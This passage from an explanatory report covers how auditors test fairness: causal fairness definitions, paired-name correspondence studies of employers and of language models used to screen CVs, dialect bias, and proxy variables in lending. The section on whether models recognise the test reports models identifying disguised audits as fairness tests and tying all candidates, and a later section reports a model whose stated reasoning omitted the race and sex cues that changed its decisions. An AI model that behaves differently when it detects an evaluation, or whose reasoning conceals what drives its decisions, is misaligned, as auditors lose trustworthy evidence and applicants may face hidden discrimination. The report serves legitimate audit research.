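The two studies tested different predictions, so they don't contradict each other. But Valério and colleagues had ruled out shared causes of race and criminal record from the start, so any link between the two had to count as an effect of race. Whether to allow for shared causes matters in practice because causal definitions of fairness generally permit differences that come from them. A score that penalised people for being born in a segregated neighbourhood could therefore meet those definitions.

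An auditor can at least calculate how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the finding. In the ten-point example, the applicant who scored 60 would pass with a bonus of five points or more, so the finding holds even if the true bonus is half the auditor's estimate. An applicant who scored 56 would need a bonus of at least nine points.

*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) turns this into a general method, which allows increasingly large violations of an assumption until the range of possible results is too wide to be useful. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) applies a similar check to hidden shared causes. In one test, even with the strongest hidden causes considered, the lower end of the confidence interval for the measured harm was about 0.21, well above the compliance threshold of 0.05. This supports the finding only if the real hidden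 causes are no stronger than those considered and act as the method assumes.

### The dispute over equal selection rates

If the causal model is this uncertain, an auditor might prefer to compare selection rates. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness is nearly equivalent to demographic parity. Demographic parity is another name for independence, which for a yes-or-no decision means equal selection rates.

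They argue that counterfactually fair decisions must have equal selection rates across groups, because they depend only on background factors, which have the same distribution in each group. They also argue that a model whose predictions already satisfy demographic parity can be counterfactually fair if the prediction itself is treated as a background factor, since changing the group then leaves the prediction unchanged.

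Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies equal selection rates, but only in the basic case where every route is forbidden and group has no shared causes with the other variables. He rejects the claim that equal selection rates imply counterfactual fairness, because calling a prediction a background factor doesn't make it a cause of anything. For example, the employer's separate cut-offs of 65 and 55 select 69% of each group whatever the correlation between a person's two possible scores, but they are counterfactually fair only if that correlation is 1. If it is zero, a rejected applicant from group B would have had a 69% chance of selection in group A.

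Rosenblatt and Witter do say that they are free to choose the causal model. Their result shows that the predictions are fair under some model, but an auditor needs to know whether they are fair under the model that describes the world. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) proves a narrower equivalence, between counterfactual fairness and demographic parity among people who share the same value of an underlying trait. Equal overall rates can hide group differences among such people. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a university that satisfies demographic parity by admitting only the women who faced the fewest barriers.

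Rosenblatt and Witter also reran the law-school study. They tested two simple methods that achieve demographic parity by giving each student the same relative position in the whole population as in their own group. These methods had errors of 0.919 and 0.921, lower than the 0.936 of the knowledge model, a more elaborate causal model. The model based on differences from predicted scores had an even lower error, 0.908, but its predictions varied significantly between groups.

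Both sides accept a point that is useful to auditors. In the basic case, where group has no shared causes with the other inputs and every causal route from group to the decision counts as unfair, unequal selection rates are enough to show that a system isn't counterfactually fair, without any structural equations. The hypothetical lender therefore fails in this case, though equal rates wouldn't prove that it passed.

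### Whether race can change on its own

Some critics object to counterfactuals that change a person's race. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that calling an act discrimination both describes and condemns it. In her view, no causal effect can establish discrimination without an account of what the racial categories mean and a moral theory of fair treatment.

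Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise a related objection to causal graphs, which assume modularity, meaning that one causal link can be altered while the others stay intact. They compare sex and race with being Catholic. Belief in the resurrection and attendance at Sunday Mass are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. Drawing them as effects of a separate "Catholic" node implies that Catholicism would stay the same if all its members went to synagogue on Saturdays instead. Similarly, they argue, the expectation that men study mathematics is part of what sex means socially. Path-specific methods have the same starting point, according to a 2019 essay in Phenomenal World, since they too switch race at the top of a graph and follow its effects.

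Kusner and colleagues treat a change of race as shorthand for several more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if all of them together are not. One example is changing the name on a job application, as researchers do in paired tests. Other defenders replace race with the decision-maker's perception of race, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) question whether an effect of perceived race is the same as racial discrimination. Perception also fits a recruiter reading CVs better than a credit model, whose inputs may reflect treatment from years earlier.

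Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) offer a newer reply in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*. They treat race as a general description of many social and physical features, much as red is a more general description of crimson. If a bird pecks at anything red, one can truthfully say that it pecked a crimson object because the object was crimson or because it was red, and nobody could change the object from red to blue while keeping it crimson. On this view, a change of race always involves a change in some of the features it describes, so there is no need to alter race on its own.

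The auditor still has to say which features make up race and which are separate from it. Suppose an applicant attended Howard University, a historically Black institution. An auditor who counts this as part of her race will change both together. Another who counts it as a qualification may hold it fixed, and could reach a different verdict. Mossé and colleagues accept that such choices are partly moral. Their framework makes the choices explicit, so the calculation has a definite meaning, but people who disagree about what race is can still reject the result.

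### Policies that leave everyone worse off

An organisation that adopted counterfactual fairness as a rule could harm the people it meant to help. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, simulated 100,000 applicants to a college that sees only race and test scores. The best policy that satisfied counterfactual fairness was a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance of admission. A different policy with the same number of places would have admitted more people from the disadvantaged group and produced more graduates.

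Counterfactual fairness requires a lottery in the simulation, with the same chance of admission for everyone, because an applicant with any given score might have had any other score as a member of the other group. The applicant with the highest chance of admission must have a chance equal to the average over all the scores she might have had in the other group. That average can equal the maximum only if everyone in the other group has the maximum chance. The same reasoning, starting from an applicant in the other group, shows that everyone in her own group has that chance too.

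Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, causal fairness rules of this kind almost always lead to policies that every decision-maker who values both graduation and diversity would reject. They note an exception when changing race shifts every score by the same amount, which they expect to be rare in practice. The employer's ten-point bonus is one such shift, which is why the separate cut-offs worked.

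These results are a reason against making the criterion a binding rule. An auditor can still estimate how many decisions would change if the group were changed, and investigate which causal paths are responsible, without requiring that number to be zero.

Lenders face a further difficulty because group membership can affect repayment. Suppose some people in group B default because prejudiced employers refuse to hire them. A lender that predicted defaults perfectly would satisfy equal opportunity, but Kusner and colleagues point out that its decisions would not be counterfactually fair. Silva considers a business owner whose community is prejudiced against him. A counterfactually fair lender would give weight to how his business would have done without the prejudice, but he still has to run it in that community, and a default would hurt both him and the bank. Silva suggests that governments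 or charities share the cost of such failures, for example through funds for borrowers or tax incentives for banks.

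## Paired tests: identical applications with a different group cue

An auditor can avoid choosing a causal model by running an experiment. In a paired test, the auditor submits applications that are identical except for a cue to group membership, usually the applicant's name, and compares the decisions. Researchers have long sent such applications to employers. More recently they have given them to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some employers now use these models to screen CVs.

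### Fictitious applicants, real employers

Earlier US studies sent matched pairs of white and minority actors to job interviews. Critics objected that two people never match in every respect, and that the actors knew the purpose of the study and could influence the result. Correspondence tests, which use written applications instead of actors, avoid both problems.

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago. They usually sent each employer four different CVs, two stronger and two weaker, because two copies of the same CV might have raised suspicion. One stronger and one weaker CV got distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other two got distinctively white names, such as Emily Walsh. Because the researchers assigned the names at random, the CVs with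 Black names and those with white names had the same qualifications on average.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran a much larger version in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each of 108 companies, each job in a different county, and sent up to four Black–white pairs of applications per job. Bommasani and colleagues later used this study as a comparison for the Pymetrics data.

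| Experiment | Applications | Contacted, white names | Contacted, Black names | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | 4,870 | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.2 points | 0.67 |
| Kline and colleagues | 83,643 | 25.1% | 23.0% | 2.1 points | 0.92 |

In the first experiment, a white name raised the chance of a callback as much as eight more years of experience did. Stronger CVs also helped white applicants more. Their callback rate rose from 8.5% for weaker CVs to 10.8% for stronger ones, while the rate for Black applicants rose only from 6.2% to 6.7%.

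Employers varied widely around these averages. Kline and colleagues estimated that the fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. They identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%. Men and women heard back equally often on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An auditor who looked only at the average would have missed this, just as combining several jobs can hide disparities in selection rates.

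### What changing a name measures

These experiments measure the effect of a name, not of race itself. Bertrand and Mullainathan say so, and point out that many Black people don't have distinctively Black names. Some employers may also not notice the name or not associate it with a race. The researchers had asked people in Chicago to guess the race of someone with each name, and dropped names such as Jerome that many people didn't read as Black.

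A name can also suggest social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared each first name's callback rate with the average education of mothers who gave their children that name, and found little relationship. Kline and colleagues found no significant differences in contact rates between individual names of the same race and sex. Both results are evidence against class as the main explanation for the racial gap, but they don't rule it out. If employers associated all the distinctively Black names equally with poverty, comparing those names with each other would not reveal it.

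Under US employment law, the employer's reason may matter less. Kline and colleagues note that an employer who lets an applicant's perceived race influence the decision has engaged in disparate treatment, whether from prejudice or from a belief about the group's average productivity. They are less sure that a paired test alone would win a case.

### Giving the pairs to a language model

A language model retains nothing from earlier, separate requests, so researchers can send it the same application twice and change only the name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) did this with 14 models from eight developers. They wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each of 6,006 real US job postings, making 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex. Their names came from the lists used in the two employer experiments.

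The researchers gave every model the same prompt, with instructions to act as a hiring manager, read one posting and one candidate profile, and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. They set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to zero.

Most pairs get the same answer twice, and these say nothing about which group the model favours. The useful ones are the discordant pairs, in which only one candidate gets a yes. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the white-named candidate gets a yes, c the number in which only the Black-named candidate does, and n the total number of pairs. Pairs with two yeses add equally to both callback rates, so they cancel out of the difference:

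gap = (b − c) / n

For GPT-3.5-turbo, OpenAI's model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443. The gap is 510 divided by 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names.

McNemar's test checks whether the discordant pairs split more unevenly than they would by chance:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

McNemar's statistic is 509² divided by 1,396, or about 186. If both kinds of discordant pair were equally likely, it would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. The statistic corresponds to a z of 13.6, while a two-proportion z-test that ignored the pairing would give a z of about 8 for the same callback rates. The paired test is more sensitive because differences between jobs and between candidates affect both halves of a pair equally.

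The four pairs for each posting aren't independent, so Gao and colleagues also estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole postings. Their conclusions did not change.

They describe GPT-3.5-turbo's gap as larger than the one among human employers, which they give as 1.6 points. But Kline and colleagues' main estimate of the employer gap is 2.1 points, about the same as GPT-3.5-turbo's. GPT-3.5-turbo said yes to 91% of candidates, while employers contacted only 24% of applicants. Its ratio of callback rates was therefore about 0.98, closer to equality than the employers' 0.92.

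### Results for fourteen models

Gaps in the table are in percentage points. Positive gaps are in favour of white names or men, and negative gaps are in favour of Black names or women. "ns" marks gaps whose 95% confidence interval includes zero.

| Model | Release | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | −0.35 (ns) | −5.80 |
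| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Nov 2024 | −0.16 (ns) | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jun 2025 | −0.37 | −0.03 (ns) |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | −0.16 (ns) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | Nov 2025 | −0.40 | Not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
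| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | −0.14 (ns) | +0.11 (ns) |
| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it a year later. This error doesn't affect the pattern. Of the 13 models released after 2023, nine significantly favoured Black names and none significantly favoured white names. Ten of the 12 with results for sex favoured women. Three of the smallest gaps, for Gemini and Grok on race and Gemma on sex, would no longer be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the number of models.

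The researchers call this a reversal between model generations and suggest that changes in how developers train models to behave may explain it. But GPT-3.5-turbo is the only 2023 model in the study, so the comparison relies on a single earlier model. The study also didn't vary the training, so it can't show what caused the change.

Names can affect individual answers even when the gap is near zero. GPT-oss-120b answered yes for only the white-named candidate in 1,382 pairs and for only the Black-named candidate in 1,421. These numbers nearly cancel, so the gap is tiny, but the answer differed in almost 12% of pairs, twice the share for GPT-3.5-turbo. Some of these differences may be random, since a model can give varying answers even at temperature zero. Sending the same application twice under the same name would have shown how many.

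### Testing the audit itself

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) examined how much a result depends on how the auditor asks the question. An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, consumer lending and emergency medical triage.

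They used five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and 12 applications in each of three domains. Each application appeared under 40 names chosen to signal race and sex. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applications at a time. For each domain and format, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white names, and women with men, making 36 comparisons in total. None was statistically significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and the reversal did not appear.

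Gao and colleagues tested only hiring, with one prompt and yes-or-no answers, so their results might not hold for a model that rates or ranks candidates. Still, the two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. In hiring and lending, the newer models rated applications with Black names about 0.05 points higher on the five-point scale, the same direction Gao and colleagues found in most models released after 2023. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap was only 0.2 points in favour of white names, with a confidence interval from 0.5 points in their favour to 0.2 points against them. One possible reason is that a name can change a yes-or-no answer only when the candidate is close to the model's cut-off, and 12 applications may include few such candidates.

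#### Whether the audit could have found a gap

A null result is informative only if the audit could have detected a gap. To check whether theirs could, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings. Their analysis estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It was less reliable for disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, where the confidence intervals included zero.

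Vohra and Ravikiran also used equivalence tests. The auditor first chooses the smallest gap that would matter, called the margin, and then checks whether the data can rule out a gap that large. For hiring, they used the gaps from the charitable aid study as margins.

| Hiring format | Margin | Largest gap the data allow |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, in points | 0.090 | 0.084 |
| Ranking, in positions | 0.067 | 0.052 |

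Both tests succeeded, but the second needed extra data, which the researchers decided to collect after seeing an inconclusive first result. The smallest ranking gaps the study could reliably detect were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so it could have missed a penalty as large as the published one in either area.

Gao and colleagues planted no disparities and set no margins, so readers must rely on their confidence intervals. For GPT-5.4-mini, the interval runs from 0.48 points in favour of Black names to 0.21 in favour of white names. This excludes a gap of more than half a point, but only for this prompt and these profiles.

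#### Position in the list

Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, about twice the largest effect of race or sex, although the difference was too uncertain to say which effect was larger. Gao and colleagues avoided this order effect by showing one candidate at a time, but an employer who gives a model a whole list of applicants won't avoid it.

The effect doesn't always favour the first candidate. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, asked four other models to choose between two CVs for jobs in India. All four chose the stronger CV more often when it came second, and two chose it less than half the time when it came first. The same study found no significant overall difference between surnames associated with disadvantaged castes or tribes and other surnames, but individual pairs could differ widely. One model gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 out of 100 and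 "Pooja Duraisamy" 78 for the same IT application, while other pairs differed in the opposite direction. A large difference in scores between two names is therefore weak evidence about how a model treats a group.

#### Whether the model recognises the test

Four identical applications under names that suggest four different races are easy to recognize as a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models such a set and asked what the request was for. Open-ended answers described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, and multiple-choice answers were "a test of fairness" every time that option was included. The models also gave all four candidates the same rank every time.

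The ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference, because the instructions allowed ties and the models also tied all the candidates when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Either way, a model that always reports a tie gives the auditor no information about its preferences.

The researchers therefore disguised the test as a ranking of applications that differed in quality. They rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position. When the models answered in their own words, they identified only 2% of these sets as fairness tests. When given a multiple-choice question, they identified 70%, but they also chose that answer for 74% of sets with no racial difference, so offering the option probably prompted it.

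Models shown a single application never described it as a fairness test in their own words. It is therefore unlikely that Gao and colleagues got their results because models recognized the test, although the researchers did not check for this.

### Why audits reach different verdicts

#### Realistic details

Many audits use short, generic prompts. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested prompts closer to those a real employer would write. All their prompts told the model not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the racial gap in interview rates was at most about 2 percentage points for each of the four open models. When they added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap for one model, Mistral Small, rose to 11 points in favour of Black candidates.

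GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash also showed gaps of 6 to 9 points with the added company details. Asking models to reason before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Whenever realistic details produced a gap, it favoured Black and female candidates. The researchers suspected that one company's diversity statements might be responsible, but removing them made little difference. The small gaps that Gao and colleagues found could therefore be a poor guide to how the same models behave in an employer's own system.

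Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or sex. The model's reasoning never mentioned either, so reading it would not have revealed their effect on the decision.

Removing names isn't enough to prevent such gaps. When the researchers replaced names with membership of a college alumni network, models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. A college could signal other things, such as prestige, but the gap mostly disappeared when the researchers altered the models' internal calculations to neutralise a pattern associated with race, which they had identified in unrelated texts. This suggests that the models had inferred race from the college.

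#### Callbacks or salaries

A model can favour different groups in different decisions. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested older models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. On average, the models were more likely to hire women than men with identical CVs, but most suggested lower pay for women. Someone who tested only hiring would have concluded that the models favoured women.

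Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a similar pay gap. They wrote 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models, several of them old or small, estimated a salary for each version while acting as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior HR expert. In both roles, every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Differences between racial groups were less consistent. For the ordinary recruiter, 19 of 30 comparisons were significant with GPT-3.5 and none with Llama.

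But these versions differed in more than the name. Male CVs described the candidate with words such as "decisive" and female CVs with words such as "empathetic", so the models could have been responding to the description. Keita and colleagues therefore swapped the descriptions on 300 CVs and tested four of the models again. With the description held fixed, a male name, title and pronouns raised the ordinary recruiter's estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% in three models, and the senior expert's estimate in only one. Male-coded descriptions raised the estimates of every model in both roles.

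For GPT-4o-mini, the name, title and pronouns had no significant effect on salary in either role, so its pay gap came mainly from the descriptions. Gao and colleagues found that the same model favoured women for callbacks when only the name differed. The follow-up experiment on salary doesn't support the claim that the model prefers to interview women but pay men more, though the headline results alone might suggest it.

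#### Dialect

Hofmann and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can respond very differently to different cues for the same group. As *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) recounts, the models described African Americans in comparatively positive terms when the researchers mentioned race explicitly, but made negative judgements when only a text's dialect implied it.

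*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) compared names and dialect as cues in 19 newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. One experiment changed the names in short biographies. The other used the same text written in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. The models answered yes or no to questions such as whether the person was hireable.

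| Cue | Average change in "hireable" answers | Models with a change in that direction |
|---|---|---|
| Black instead of white name | +3.1 points | 19 of 19 |
| African American instead of standard English | −30.5 points | 19 of 19 |

An audit that used only names would have suggested that these models slightly favour Black applicants. Törnberg suggests, though he didn't test this directly, that developers can easily notice and correct different scores for "Emily" and "Lakisha", but that a penalty for dialect is harder to spot.

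The dialect result rests on 15 pairs of self-introductions, to which Törnberg systematically added dialect features, so real applicants' writing might produce a smaller effect. An employer could also argue that the style of a cover letter is relevant to some jobs, which is harder to say of a name. But the models also rated the dialect writers as less intelligent and less self-disciplined on average, which a job's writing requirements wouldn't justify.

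Showing texts side by side may increase dialect bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, compared tweets with the same meaning in two varieties of English. Retraining a model reduced average bias for some stereotypes, but the improvement did not consistently hold when the model saw both tweets together. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such effect when they tested names, so an auditor shouldn't assume a result for one cue applies to another.

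### Designing a sound paired test

The auditor should write the application first and then add the group cue. If a language model writes the two versions separately, it may accidentally give one candidate slightly better experience. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the staffing company ManpowerGroup, recommends this order. It also suggests using different models to write and score the applications, because a model may give higher scores to text in its own style. The paper's test includes both qualified and unqualified candidates, so it can detect unfair promotions as well as unfair rejections.

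Each application should appear equally often with each group's names. Vohra and Ravikiran got this wrong in one of their side experiments. The applications with Black names happened to be weaker, with an average rating of 2.96 under the original instructions, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. This produced an apparent penalty of 0.32 points for Black names, which fell to 0.01 when they compared the same applications.

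The auditor should use many names and at least one other realistic cue, and check that the system detects the cues. If it doesn't, a small gap between two groups is weak evidence that it treats them equally. In Keita and colleagues' study, four models almost always identified the intended group for the Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic versions, but for only 48% of the Native American versions and 8% of the white ones. Most of the other answers were "cannot tell".

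The test should use the employer's or lender's actual prompt, settings and type of output. If the system ranks people, the auditor should rotate the list order and measure how far each candidate moves and whether changing the cue takes anyone across the shortlist cut-off.

The number of pairs should depend on the smallest gap worth finding. If the decision differs in 6% of pairs, about the share for GPT-3.5-turbo, the auditor needs roughly 1,200 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a two-percentage-point gap and roughly 19,000 for a half-point gap. The auditor should also send some applications twice without changes, to measure random variation, and plant a disparity of known size to confirm that the analysis can find it.

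### Why a pass doesn't rule out disparate impact

Suppose an auditor sends the hypothetical lender 1,000 pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's name. The lender's model uses neither names nor group membership, so both applications in every pair get the same decision. With no discordant pairs, the lender passes the test, yet its approval rates for real applicants differ by 30 percentage points between groups.

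A paired test can't detect a gap in approval rates that comes from real differences between the groups' incomes, debts and credit histories, because it gives both groups the same ones. Duke Power's diploma requirement would also have passed, since the company could have rejected every applicant without a diploma, whatever their race. Yet a much smaller share of Black men than white men in North Carolina had one.

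Passing a paired test is evidence about disparate treatment only for the cues, applications and decisions tested. Kline and colleagues warn that their experiment could miss discrimination at later stages of hiring, or against applicants whose qualifications differ from those of the fictitious applicants. For example, a lender that treats two names alike might still penalise dialect in an applicant's written explanation of a missed payment.

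An auditor therefore needs selection rates for real applicants alongside the paired test. If the hypothetical lender passes the paired test but its approval rates differ widely between groups, the auditor should next examine the inputs its model uses, such as income, address and payment history.

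## How other variables stand in for a protected characteristic

A hypothetical lender approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B, even though its model does not use group as an input. Some of the model's inputs may be proxy variables, which carry information about a protected characteristic and can stand in for it. For example, a home address can be a proxy for race because people of different races often live in different districts.

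Researchers call leaving the protected characteristic out of a model "fairness through unawareness". It was long the usual approach in finance, but Chhun and colleagues consider it largely obsolete because AI models use so many overlapping variables that they can reconstruct the missing one. Still, Hurlin and colleagues found that most gender differences in their credit models were no longer statistically significant after they removed gender. The effect of removing a characteristic depends on how much of the missing information the other inputs can supply.

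### What deleting the group column does

Suppose an applicant's creditworthiness depends on home ownership and group:

Y = βX + γA

In this example, Y is creditworthiness in points. X is 1 for homeowners and 0 for everyone else, and A is 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of group B. Owning a home adds β = 2 points in itself, and belonging to group A adds γ = 5 points, perhaps because employers treat its members better.

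Group and home ownership are related. If 70% of homeowners and 30% of other applicants belong to group A, the average of A rises by 0.4 when X goes from 0 to 1. With δ for this slope:

A = 0.3 + δX + u

Here u is the part of group membership that home ownership doesn't predict. Substituting this into the first equation gives:

Y = 0.3γ + (β + γδ)X + γu

If the developer deletes A and fits a linear regression, u becomes part of the error. Because u is unrelated to X, the regression gives X a weight of β + γδ, which is 2 + 5 × 0.4, or 4. Statisticians call the extra γδ omitted-variable bias. The weight on home ownership is now twice β because home ownership also predicts group membership.

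| Applicant | Actual points | Predicted without the group column |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, homeowner | 7 | 5.5 |
| Group A, not a homeowner | 5 | 1.5 |
| Group B, homeowner | 2 | 5.5 |
| Group B, not a homeowner | 0 | 1.5 |

If half of all applicants own a home, the average gap between the groups is 5.8 points with the group column and 1.6 without it. If home ownership counted only for its own two points, the gap would be 0.8. Deleting the column therefore removes most of the gap, but half of what remains arises because home ownership stands in for group membership. The extra penalty falls on people in both groups who don't own a home, because home ownership is less common in group B.

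A model more flexible than linear regression can use an input as a proxy for group membership even if the two are uncorrelated. Suppose members of group B are common among applicants with very low or very high values of some input, but rare in the middle. The share of group B then has no overall upward or downward slope, so a linear regression cannot use the input as a proxy. A model built from decision trees can, by lowering the scores at both ends. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020) call this triangulation in *Predictably Unequal*.

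### How weak clues combine

Inputs that are each weakly related to a protected characteristic can together predict it accurately. Suppose each of several yes-or-no inputs is true of 60% of group A and 40% of group B, the groups are the same size, and the inputs are unrelated within each group. Someone who guessed an applicant's group from one input would be right 60% of the time. Using the majority of 11 inputs would raise this to 75%, and using 101 would raise it to about 98%. Real inputs carry overlapping information, so accuracy usually rises more slowly as inputs are added.

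Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that models could identify patients' self-reported race from medical images, which human experts generally can't do. For x-rays, the AUC (the measure of ranking accuracy used earlier) was 0.91 to 0.99. The researchers then tested how well more obvious clues predicted race.

| Information used to predict race | AUC |
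|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body size together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Chest x-ray | Above 0.95 |

Combining the known clues helped only a little, so the study doesn't show that these particular weak proxies are together enough to predict race. Gichoya and colleagues think these proxies and other features could be partly responsible, but they couldn't identify any that explained how the models predicted race. The models could still do so after the researchers removed information about bone density, and in most cases one ninth of an image was almost as informative as the whole. An auditor who removed every proxy on a list like this one would have left most of the information about race in place.

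### Three reasons a variable can predict

A variable may predict loan repayment only because it reveals the borrower's group, as membership of an ethnic association might. Another may predict repayment directly but also differ by group, as existing debts often do. Many variables predict in both ways. An address can indicate the value of the house that secures a loan, as well as the likely race of the person who lives there.

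In the home ownership example, with δ fixed at 0.4, the three cases look like this:

| Case | Own effect (β) | Group effect (γ) | Weight after deleting group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only reveals the group | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Predicts for its own reasons | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mixture | 2 | 5 | 4 |

In the first two cases, home ownership gets the same weight and produces the same 0.8-point gap, so nobody could distinguish the cases by examining only the finished model. A variable that does only what the lender says it does can therefore look just like a stand-in for group membership. The lender may still have to justify using it, because it does cause a gap.

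*KAISEN*, the diagnostic for clinical models mentioned earlier, shows how large this false signal can be. Its probe gives patients from a disadvantaged group the other group's values in suspect columns, then measures how far their predicted risk moves on a scale from 0 to 1. In synthetic diabetes data, the average movement was 0.398 when the developers had deliberately distorted the suspect columns, and 0.282, about 70% as much, when they had included only ordinary differences in risk.

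The developers corrected for this by subtracting the diagnostic's reading for a matched population without the distortion, and it then identified the right cause in all 144 controlled trials. A hospital has no such population, so it cannot make this correction. The diagnostic also could return only one cause. When the developers combined distorted columns with faulty labels, it identified the model as the cause in 21 trials and the labels in 27, though both were at fault in every trial. The earlier trials with the wrong columns showed that it can also miss a proxy effect completely, without warning. Its developers recommend choosing and justifying the suspect columns before the audit, and reporting them with the result.

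### Predicting the group from the inputs

An auditor usually starts by training a second model to predict group membership from the first model's inputs. For the hypothetical lender, a model using only credit history could guess group A for long histories and group B for short ones, and it would be right for 1,600 of the 2,000 applicants (900 in group A and 700 in group B).

This measures what a model could learn about group membership, but the lender's model may not use that information. For example, credit history could predict repayment equally well in both groups and still reveal which group an applicant belongs to.

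If a model predicts a protected characteristic poorly from other data, that doesn't prove the information is absent, because a better model might find it. Gichoya and colleagues discuss an earlier study that predicted sensitive attributes from 1,296 patients' chest x-rays with an AUC of only 0.66. They suspect that the way an existing model was adapted for that study weakened the result.

The auditor can get closer to finding out whether a model uses a protected characteristic by examining the model's internal calculations. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, a preprint of the medical imaging study, trained a model to detect disease in chest x-rays. They then replaced its final layer with a new one trained to predict race, and froze everything else. The new layer predicted race with an AUC of 0.86, so the model carried a good deal of information about race even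 though it had been trained only to detect disease. But the original final layer might have ignored that information. The researchers say their main concern is that a model could use its ability to predict race to make worse decisions for one group, and that radiologists looking at the same images wouldn't notice.

### Removing or adjusting a suspect variable

An auditor can remove a variable, retrain the model and see whether the gap between groups shrinks. But if the variable is home ownership, for example, and it overlaps with address, address may take over much of its weight in the retrained model. The gap would then hardly change, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that home ownership had not contributed to it. If the gap does shrink, the auditor still doesn't know why, since removing any useful input that differs by group could have that effect.

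Residualising keeps the variable but subtracts the part that group predicts. In the simplest version, the auditor subtracts the group's average from each person's value. If half of all applicants own a home, 70% of group A and 30% of group B are homeowners, and the adjusted values are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Homeowner | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Not a homeowner | −0.7 | −0.3 |

Both groups now average zero, so the adjusted variable is uncorrelated with group. This works for a linear model but makes the problem worse for a flexible one such as a decision tree, which could identify everyone's group perfectly because each of the four values occurs in only one group. The adjustment also removes differences that might be legitimate. The lender would need to know each applicant's group to calculate the values, which could raise a disparate treatment problem.

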